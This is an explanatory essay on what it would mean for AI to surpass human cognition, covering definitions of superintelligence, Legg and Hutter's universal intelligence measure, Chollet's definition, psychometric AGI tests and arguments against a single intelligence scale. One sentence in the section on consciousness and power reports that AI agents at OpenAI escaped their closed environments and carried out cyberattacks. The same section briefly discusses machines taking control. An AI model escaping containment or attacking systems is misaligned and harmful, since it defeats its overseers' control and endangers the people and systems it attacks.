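# What it would mean for an artificial system to exceed human cognitive abilities

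## What the claim says and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a text or proving a theorem. Since the early 1950s, mathematicians and philosophers have predicted that such machines will one day exceed human cognitive abilities, and some people now say they already do. A cognitive ability is a capacity to perceive, remember, learn, reason, plan or understand. The prediction is partly about engineering, but its meaning is also unsettled, because machines have beaten people at some mental tasks for generations and hardly anyone concluded that they exceed human cognition.

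A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human thinking, mentions Deep Blue alongside AlphaZero, a Google program that plays chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) at a superhuman level. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists bats alongside calculators and chess programs, because bats interpret sonar signals better than people do.

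All of these systems lack range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in full view of its camera could not make a legal move. A domain is a field of tasks that draw on related abilities, such as arithmetic, chess or conversation. A narrow system works in only one or a few domains, however well it performs in them. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls a narrow system that greatly outdoes people a "savant", and counts the pocket calculator as one. The paper includes a hypothetical diagram of 20 domains, in which a circle marks human performance. The savant's line lies outside the circle in two domains, and a superintelligence's line does so in 17.

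Researchers call an artificial system that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks an artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their definitions vary a good deal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a sample of them. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", compares AI systems with people at their jobs. According to press reports that the paper cites, OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits, a test that involves no comparison with the human mind.

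### Four definitions of something beyond the human

Discussions of AI beyond AGI usually start with an article by the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Taken literally, this requires the machine to beat the best chess player at chess, the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy. Good then observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. That step requires the machine to surpass people only at designing machines. In the excerpts collected by organism.earth,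 Good wrote that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people had the advantage in imagination, but he still thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

An early definition by Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, relaxed Good's "all" a little. It describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and it counts social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among them. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, even though they do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

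In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's intelligence explosion, Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Chalmers acknowledged that these grades presuppose that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. For the sake of argument, he assumed a measure that gives every system a single value. On such a measure, an AI+ could exceed the most intelligent human overall and still lose to a specialist in the specialist's own field, which Good's definition would not allow. For readers who doubt that any such measure exists, because the meaning of "more intelligent" varies with the definition of intelligence, Chalmers suggested comparing systems on specific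 cognitive capacities, such as programming ability, without using the word "intelligence". The claim that machines exceed us then becomes a separate claim for each capacity.

Recent papers tend to quote the definition in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), under which an intellect counts as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He called this definition tentative, and several of its words leave room for judgement. Performance is what a system or person does on a task under given conditions, so this definition compares results, whereas the 1998 version compared intellects with brains. It also drops the word "best", so readers have to decide whether "humans" means average people or experts. That choice matters a great deal for a system close to the threshold, but hardly at all for one far above everybody.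 "Of interest" excludes domains that nobody cares about but doesn't specify whose interest counts. *AI as IA* quotes Bostrom as adding that the definition leaves open how a superintelligence is built and whether it has qualia, the felt qualities of conscious experience.

| Term | What it compares | With which humans | Required lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | All intellectual activities | Any man, however clever | Far ahead |
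| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998) | Practically every field | The best human brains | Much smarter |
| AI+ (Chalmers) | Intelligence, on one measure | The most intelligent human | Any |
| AI++ (Chalmers) | Intelligence, on one measure | The most intelligent human | At least the gap between that human and a mouse |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 2014) | Performance in virtually all domains of interest | "Humans" | Great |

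### The four blanks

None of these definitions states the conditions of the comparison or settles what sort of lead the machine must have. A complete version of the claim "this system exceeds humans" would specify which abilities, which humans, under what conditions, and whether the system exceeds them in degree or in kind. Without these details, two people can argue about the claim without disagreeing about any fact. Even the claim that a strong modern chess engine exceeds humans at chess, which is a fairly easy case, takes some work to specify fully.

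Being better than humans "at chess" could mean winning games or judging positions. Engines are far better than humans at winning. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* cites a November 2020 win by the engine Komodo over Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top grandmasters, despite a handicap of two pawns. The same post describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing, while Black survives by moving the king back and forth. A human player sees that this is a draw, but Stockfish, an engine that relies heavily on deep search, rates White as clearly winning and corrects its rating only as the moves go by. One odd position has little effect on the engine's playing strength, but it shows that an engine can be better than humans at winning games and still be worse at some of the judgements that games involve.

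The strongest version of the claim compares the program with every living player, including champions. A weaker version would compare it with the average adult, and most adults play badly. A team of grandmasters consulting one another might be a stronger opponent than any individual. Bostrom's 2014 book, in lines that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes a machine that first matches a human baseline and only later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, which is a far higher standard. The comparison also depends on the date, because people with brain implants might one day think better than anyone does now. Chalmers therefore set the standard at current human levels and counted people with such implants on the artificial side.

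The conditions of a chess match include the time for each move, the computer that runs the program and the reference material each side may consult. A grandmaster would be harder to beat with a week for every move than in a five-minute game. Conditions also affect what a performance shows about ability. A champion with a high fever may lose to a club player, but nobody would conclude that the champion had lost the ability to play. Chalmers's rule of thumb is that someone who has a capacity will exercise it if they are sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. He concedes that it can be unclear whether circumstances keep a capacity from showing or mean that it was never there, and says that limited resources could count as either. Published test results for AI systems raise the same difficulty because they also depend on who took the test and how. The human baseline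 is the set of people, conditions and scoring with which a system's result is compared.

The remaining distinction is between advantages of degree and advantages of kind. An advantage is one of kind if more speed, more memory or more copies of a human-level mind would not provide it. A chess engine examines far more positions than a person can, but a patient person with a board could follow any one of its lines of play to the end, so its advantage is probably one of degree. Chalmers's mouse is harder to classify. Few people think a mouse would learn chess if it had more time, which suggests a difference in kind, but his definition of AI++ places mouse, human and machine on one scale and treats the gaps between them as differences in amount. He also holds that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a system that merely ran faster would not count as more intelligent.

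With the blanks filled in, the claim about the engine is roughly that the program beats every living human player in games at ordinary tournament time limits, and that its advantage is one of degree. This is true, but it is much narrower than a claim about human cognition, which would have to cover most of what people do with their minds. Each ability added to the list means filling in the other blanks again. For example, it is much harder to say who is best at general wisdom, or what a fair contest in it would look like, than to say who the best human chess player is.

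### Consciousness, power and unlimited self-improvement

People often confuse the claim about cognitive abilities with three others: that AI is conscious, that it has power over people, and that it will improve itself without limit. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other three without contradiction.

Chalmers took the same position on consciousness as Bostrom but stated it more explicitly. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine could reproduce the behaviour of a human brain and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees with them, but for this argument he avoided the dispute by stipulating that intelligence be measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He reasoned that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise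 hold that a machine need not be conscious to act intelligently, and they give chess programs as an example. Because Chalmers's stipulation covers only outputs, a reader who thinks intelligence is something more can accept all his conclusions and still deny that the machine is intelligent, let alone more intelligent than a person.

The idea of machines exceeding human cognitive abilities has been linked with power from the start. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should therefore expect them to take control. The second prediction doesn't follow from the first alone, because whether a more capable machine takes control also depends on what it aims at and what people connect it to. Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov but controlled only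 its side of the board, while a very simple program running a power station has considerable power over people and almost no cognitive ability. Good separated ability from control when he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers lists taking over the world among several specific capacities, along with doing science and being happy, and treats it as an open question whether each would grow with intelligence.

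Unlimited self-improvement is a further prediction, which enters Chalmers's argument in the last of three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. A machine more intelligent than any human could exist even if the last premise were false. That premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes how this might fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, which in turn yields a 2.5% gain. If the gains keep halving, even an endless series of generations improves intelligence by only about 21% in total. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind runaway self-improvement are implausible. Even Chalmers does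 not expect infinite growth, because physics sets limits, though he doubts that human brains are anywhere near them. He also notes that a system far below human level overall could in principle start the process of self-improvement if it were good at improving itself.

The question has practical consequences in late 2026 because the word "superintelligence" now appears in company names and draft laws. Hundreds of public figures signed a call in October 2025 for a ban on developing it, and in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a bill that would halt such work in the United States. Public concern grew sharply this year after AI agents at OpenAI escaped their closed environments and carried out cyberattacks. Anyone who wants to ban or build superintelligence needs a way to tell when a system has reached it, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to go on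 combining superhuman performance in some domains with subhuman performance in others.

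## How intelligence is defined, and what "more intelligent" means on each definition

Judging whether a machine has become more intelligent than people requires a definition of intelligence, and experts have never agreed on one. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that when two psychologists reported the definitions of two dozen prominent colleagues in 1986, all of them differed somewhat. Chalmers set the problem aside by assuming a measure that gives every system a single value. Most of the measures other researchers have proposed treat intelligence as success in reaching goals across many environments, as efficiency in learning new skills, or as a profile of scores on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. All of these allow degrees, but they differ on whether intelligence has a maximum and on where humans stand, so "more intelligent than a human" means something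 different on each. Some philosophers instead define intelligence as a rational being's relation to itself, which may not be a quantity.

### Reaching goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) began with ten definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. Nearly all describe an individual that deals with surroundings it does not fully know and succeeds or fails at some goal. Legg and Hutter summarized this by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that sentence into a formula.

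In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but a player who notices that the coins are biased should switch. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Since the environment determines what earns a reward, the same framework can describe chess, a puzzle or an exam, and the agent can be a program or a person pressing buttons. The agent's intelligence is

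Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent collects in that environment on average. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward is at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. E is the set of all such environments that are computable, meaning that a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for far more than complex ones. Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total, which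 Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights need a justification because nobody can give equal weight to all of the infinitely many computable environments. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask for the number that follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58. Test setters mark 10 as correct, so Legg and Hutter conclude that a preference for simple patterns is part of what we mean by intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

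This disagreement matters because the weights can decide which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose there were only two environments, X with a complexity of 2 bits and Y with a complexity of 5 bits. X then has a weight of 1/4 and Y has a weight of 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, so its score is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.228. Agent B expects 0.5 in X and a perfect 1.0 in Y, but its score is only about 0.156 because Y has so little weight. If the two complexities were swapped, B would score higher than A.

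| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if K(X) = 2 and K(Y) = 5 | Score if K(X) = 5 and K(Y) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

Neither agent behaves any differently in the last column.

Once someone has fixed the weights, every agent has a score on a single scale. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that records which actions brought rewards after which observations and usually repeats the best of them.

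A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the maximum score on the scale. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with past experience, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so no computer can run AIXI, and every real machine scores below the maximum.

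Legg and Hutter left open how humans would score. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but they noted that much of the brain specialises in information from human senses and wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms. Finding out would require experiments. A practical test is hard to build because a computer can only approach the true value over an unlimited amount of calculation, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. "This machine exceeds humans" has a precise meaning on this definition, but nobody knows the human score.

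### Who chooses the weights?

The swap in the example could really happen, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the idealised computer that runs the programs, called the reference machine. A task that needs only a short program on one reference machine may need a longer one on another, just as a task may take one line in one programming language and a page in another. The difference is never more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. A small constant hardly matters when complexities run to millions of bits, but it has a large effect on the weights, because each bit changes a weight by a factor of two. In the example, changing each environment's complexity by three bits was enough to reverse the ranking.

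Legg and Hutter (2007) knew that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without some such restriction the effect has almost no limit. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action earns it either the maximum reward or nothing forever. If the reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

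Their general result uses a subtler version of the same trick. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. For any policy that a program can carry out, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. A reference machine that makes this environment very simple gives it so much weight that the policy scores almost as high as any agent can, even if the policy is to do nothing. On a suitable reference machine, a version of AIXI built for a different machine scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

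Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine to use instead. They mention Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one by working out how readily each machine simulates the others and looking for a stable distribution over all of them, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that need just a short translation program to and from some trusted machine, which leaves open how to choose the trusted machine. Even then, short translations may not prevent bias. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the rigged machine can run any program written for the original with at most 10 extra bits, even though it favours the chosen policy wherever that policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum. Translating in the other direction takes a longer program if the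 favoured policy is complicated, but not if it is a simple one such as doing nothing.

Some remedies change AIXI but not the measure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an unlucky choice of prior weights can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and that extra exploration eases the problem. An agent that explores more may recover from bad initial assumptions, but its score still depends on the weight given to each environment.

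Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in every computable environment, so which of two agents scores higher depends on how the environments are weighted. Wherever two agents first choose different actions, some environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. People therefore do better than any given machine in some computable environments and worse in others. Most of these environments are bizarre and nobody would care about them, which is a reason to limit the comparison to tasks that matter, but the score would then no longer be universal in Legg and Hutter's sense.

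### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, accepts this limit and thinks intelligence exists only relative to some range of tasks. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which holds that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight. Legg and Hutter had answered a similar objection by saying that the theorem does not affect their measure because it weights problems unequally. Chollet instead argues from the theorem that any system, including a human, can be good at learning only within what he calls its scope of application.

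One of Chollet's examples is the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of points. People very quickly find nearly the best route when there are few points on a flat map, probably because our brains evolved to find their way around. When asked for the longest route, the same people do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People also handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which is general in the sense that a fit person tends to run, swim and climb better than an unfit one, but which would not help anyone on the surface of Venus.

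Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills within a given scope of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knows before it starts), its experience (such as practice time) and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise for the same time on tasks they could not foresee, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

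On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in the solution or by providing unlimited practice. An engineer can build in the solution by studying a type of IQ question and writing a program to answer it. Chollet thinks such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a mathematical proof, since the engineer did the thinking. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, gained its skill through practice. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet points out that even a program that only looks up the nearest match in a table could master any video game, if the table stored enough situations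 with a good response to each.

High skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person because people must learn the game, using abilities that would also serve for many other things. Deep Blue did not learn chess that way, so its victories do not support the same inference.

Chollet separates the intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. A procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one particular game is a skill program. For a language model, we could treat either the training process or the finished model as the learner. The training process learns from far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. If we treat the finished model as the learner, that training counts as prior knowledge, and the test is how quickly the model learns something new from a few examples. The second option is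 closer to how we would test an adult, but either way the learner has much more experience or prior knowledge than a person, and Chollet's definition requires us to correct for that.

Chollet's definition allows degrees of intelligence and sets no maximum. Any single task presumably has a limit, because no learner can get more information from a set of examples than the set contains, but Chollet sees no reason in principle why human efficiency should be the upper bound. A machine could surpass humans by learning the same range of tasks more efficiently or by learning a wider range. He rejects a single absolute scale for all minds and recommends measuring machines against people, since human tasks are the only range we know how to assess. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. To keep the comparison fair, the puzzles rely only on the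 kinds of knowledge that one theory in developmental psychology attributes to infants: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. On Chollet's definition the child may well be, because knowing more does not count as being more intelligent. For the same reason, a machine that knows every published fact is no more intelligent than people unless it also learns better than they do.

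Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the person merely because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against counting brain size or computing power, but it does not really affect Chollet, who measures efficiency relative to prior knowledge and practice. Legg and Hutter's own measure also favours fast learners, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards. They disagree with Chollet about the knowledge a system starts with, which they credit in full and he subtracts.

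*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet says he wants a useful target for research and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. His definition is hard to apply exactly, because we would need to quantify everything a person and a machine each know at the start. His formal treatment uses the same branch of mathematics as Legg and Hutter's and also assumes a fixed reference machine, so the choice of machine may affect its results too.

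The German philosopher Max Scheler proposed a stricter definition based on novelty. He held that an organism behaves intelligently if it responds suddenly and appropriately to a situation new to both it and its species, without trial and error and independently of earlier attempts. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible, consider this the best definition available. They accept that AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, plays better than any human but deny that it is more intelligent, because it cannot solve kinds of problem that are new to it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the claim that AGI is impossible against the argument that a computer could in principle do anything a brain does, and against the evidence from rising test scores.

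Scheler's definition sorts behaviour into intelligent and unintelligent. We could derive degrees of intelligence from it by measuring how often a creature meets the condition or how unfamiliar the situations are, but a machine that never meets it would not be on the scale. But excluding trial and error looks too strict. A chemist who finds a new reaction after forty failed experiments has surely behaved intelligently, and on Chollet's definition, finding it in forty attempts when other people need four hundred would count towards the chemist's intelligence. It is also hard to show that a situation is new to a system trained on a large part of the internet.

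### Human test scores and the g factor

Psychometricians, who measure mental abilities with tests, have studied how people differ more than what intelligence is in general. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test, such as reasoning, tend to do well on others, such as language or spatial patterns. He called the common factor behind these correlations g, for general intelligence. Other psychologists divided intelligence into separate abilities, with seven in one theory and 120 in another, according to Legg and Hutter's survey. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has accumulated.

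The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model combines these ideas in a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as working memory and visual processing are below it, and each broad ability divides into narrow ones such as remembering a short list of digits. The model is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together.

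Because g comes from correlations, it describes how scores vary across a population, and a single machine has no such correlations. We could test many AI models and look for a common factor among them, and studies have found that AI systems' capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training. But such a factor would reflect how companies build AI models, and it could be quite different from g in humans. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" with little reference to the psychologists who already had a definition of it.

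An IQ score is a kind of rank. Test publishers try their questions on a large sample of people and convert the results so that the average is 100 and most people fall between 85 and 115. A score of 130 means the person did better than about 98% of the comparison group. If scores followed a perfect bell curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of around 195. An IQ of 300 would therefore be beyond any rank in the actual human population. We could say that a machine with that score had outscored everyone, but we could not use the score to measure by how much.

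Lower scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. A test takes an hour or two and covers only a few kinds of question, yet it predicts how people will do at school because human abilities tend to be correlated. Legg and Hutter point out that this inference assumes the person is not just a collection of special-purpose routines for answering IQ questions. A computer could be just that, and might get a respectable score by completing number series and matching shapes while being nearly useless at anything else. The tests also leave out every task that people cannot do, so they cannot reveal abilities that a machine has and humans lack.

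### A definition of AGI from the human profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by testing the whole range of abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model instead of using a single IQ number. It defines AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at using them. The paper adapts tests that psychologists use on people and groups them under ten broad abilities. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

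| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores are very uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A person with these scores could do calculus but would forget every conversation as soon as it ended. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, partly because of this memory problem.

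The scale also stops at 100%, so it cannot show any improvement beyond that point. A machine that adds a million times faster than any person can get only one percentage point for speed with numbers, the same as a person who is quick at sums. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient adult who has mastered every tested ability, which is a higher standard than having a degree. A system could therefore outscore many adults and still fall short of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and offer no score for it.

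We could remove the limit for some of the tests by using the raw results. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and it makes sense to say that a computer can repeat a million. But this gives a separate comparison for each ability, so anyone who wants a single verdict has to decide how to weigh repeating a million digits against, say, a poor understanding of other people's motives.

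Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English, that other weights would have been reasonable, and that different graders could give the same system different totals. The most serious problem is that the scores are added together. A system with a total of 90% but a zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that the total conceals, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which fits badly with a total that lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another.

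It's also debatable how far a human template should apply to a machine. AI developers often make up for poor long-term memory by giving a model a very long text to read before it answers, such as a record of everything that has happened so far. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and do not accept it as memory, partly because it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. That objection would no longer apply if the method became efficient and reliable. The objection left would be that people do not remember things this way, which is a weak reason to deny that a machine can remember.

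*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge claims about AGI, rates the psychometric approach highly because it draws on a century of work on test design and specifies the comparison group. It concludes that the systems in the 2025 study fail the definition, which requires matching a well-educated adult across the whole profile. It also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. People taking psychological tests also answer other people's questions, but outside the test room they decide for themselves what to think about, and a system could match them on every test without ever doing this.

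### A look-up table that outscores everyone

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A larger table could list every possible sequence of observations, rewards and actions up to some great length, together with the action that AIXI would take next. It would need far too many entries for anyone to build, but it is finite and well defined. Leike and Hutter use such a table to prove that programs can come as close as we like to the maximum score for universal intelligence.

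On Legg and Hutter's definition, the table is more intelligent than every human if it is long enough and no human already has the maximum score. They accept this kind of result, saying they do not care whether an agent is clever inside or just an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds. The table would also appear to learn. In the coin game, it would change its guesses after a run of biased tosses, because it has a separate entry for every possible run.

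The table would at first score very badly under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. AIXI starts with no knowledge of English or history, so the table would have to be taught such subjects before it could take the tests. It might then reach 100%, the maximum score.

On Chollet's definition, the table is far less intelligent than a toddler, because all of its skill was there from the start and experience adds no entries, while a toddler can learn to stack blocks in an afternoon. Any intelligence involved belongs to the process that filled in the table.

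## Ranking minds whose strengths differ

People often talk about intelligence as though it were like height. A mouse has a little, a chimpanzee has more, a person has still more, and a machine might one day have more than any of us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model, the assumption that one scale can rank all minds, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Chalmers's comparison of mouse, human and AI++ relies on it, and so does any graph of an intelligence explosion, because it plots intelligence as a single quantity against time.

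The linear model also supports the usual story of progress in AI, in which narrow systems come first, then AGI at about our level, and then superintelligence. Narrow systems rank below us in this story even when they beat us at their own task, so the scale must give a lot of weight to the range of tasks a system can do, though it's hard to say how much.

### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that "human-level intelligence" is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled threshold. People tend to revise it when machines reach it, as they did after computers mastered chess. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Some of this revision is reasonable, though, because skill at chess turned out to be poor evidence of a machine's other abilities.

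The vagueness is a more serious problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that combines a system's results on different cognitive tasks into one number, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They apply this even to a formula that covers and weights every type of cognitive task and gives a low total to any system with a severe weakness in something important. Leike and Hutter's proofs about reference machines make a similar point about one particular formula, but this argument applies to any formula.

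The human standard is arguably unprincipled because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. People learn languages easily, but they are bad at abstract logic, read and calculate slowly, and forget much of what they learn. Apes presumably have some general intelligence too, yet nobody uses them as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea, so a dolphin that judged us by our performance there would be as unfair as we are when we fault a chess program for being unable to drive. This objection has less force against the claim that machines exceed human cognitive abilities, because anyone who makes that claim has deliberately chosen human abilities as the standard.

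Minds with different strengths could still be placed on a scale if a single general intelligence lay behind performance in many domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it does. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to combine it with solving word puzzles in one score. If we leave vision out of general intelligence, we leave out a large part of what most people's minds do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to list and weight the goals and environments.

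In place of the scale, they propose a contrast between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than both. We should therefore expect an AI system to combine great ability with errors that few people would make. For example, someone can cause an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, to mislabel a picture by altering it in ways the human eye can't detect. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people don't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. People also make consistent mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general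 intelligence.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls today's chatbots "savant systems". She uses "savant" more broadly than *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, which applied it to pocket calculators. Her savants have a wide range of abilities, some far above human level and others below it. To behave just like a normal human, they would have to improve at some things and get worse at others. A machine could therefore become superintelligent without first becoming humanlike, so people who expect a humanlike stage to warn them of superintelligence may react too late.

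The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) had already gone further in *The AI Cargo Cult*, where he wrote that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and Kelly argued that we have no way to rank a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He expected AI to produce many new kinds of mind that differ from ours but are not above them.

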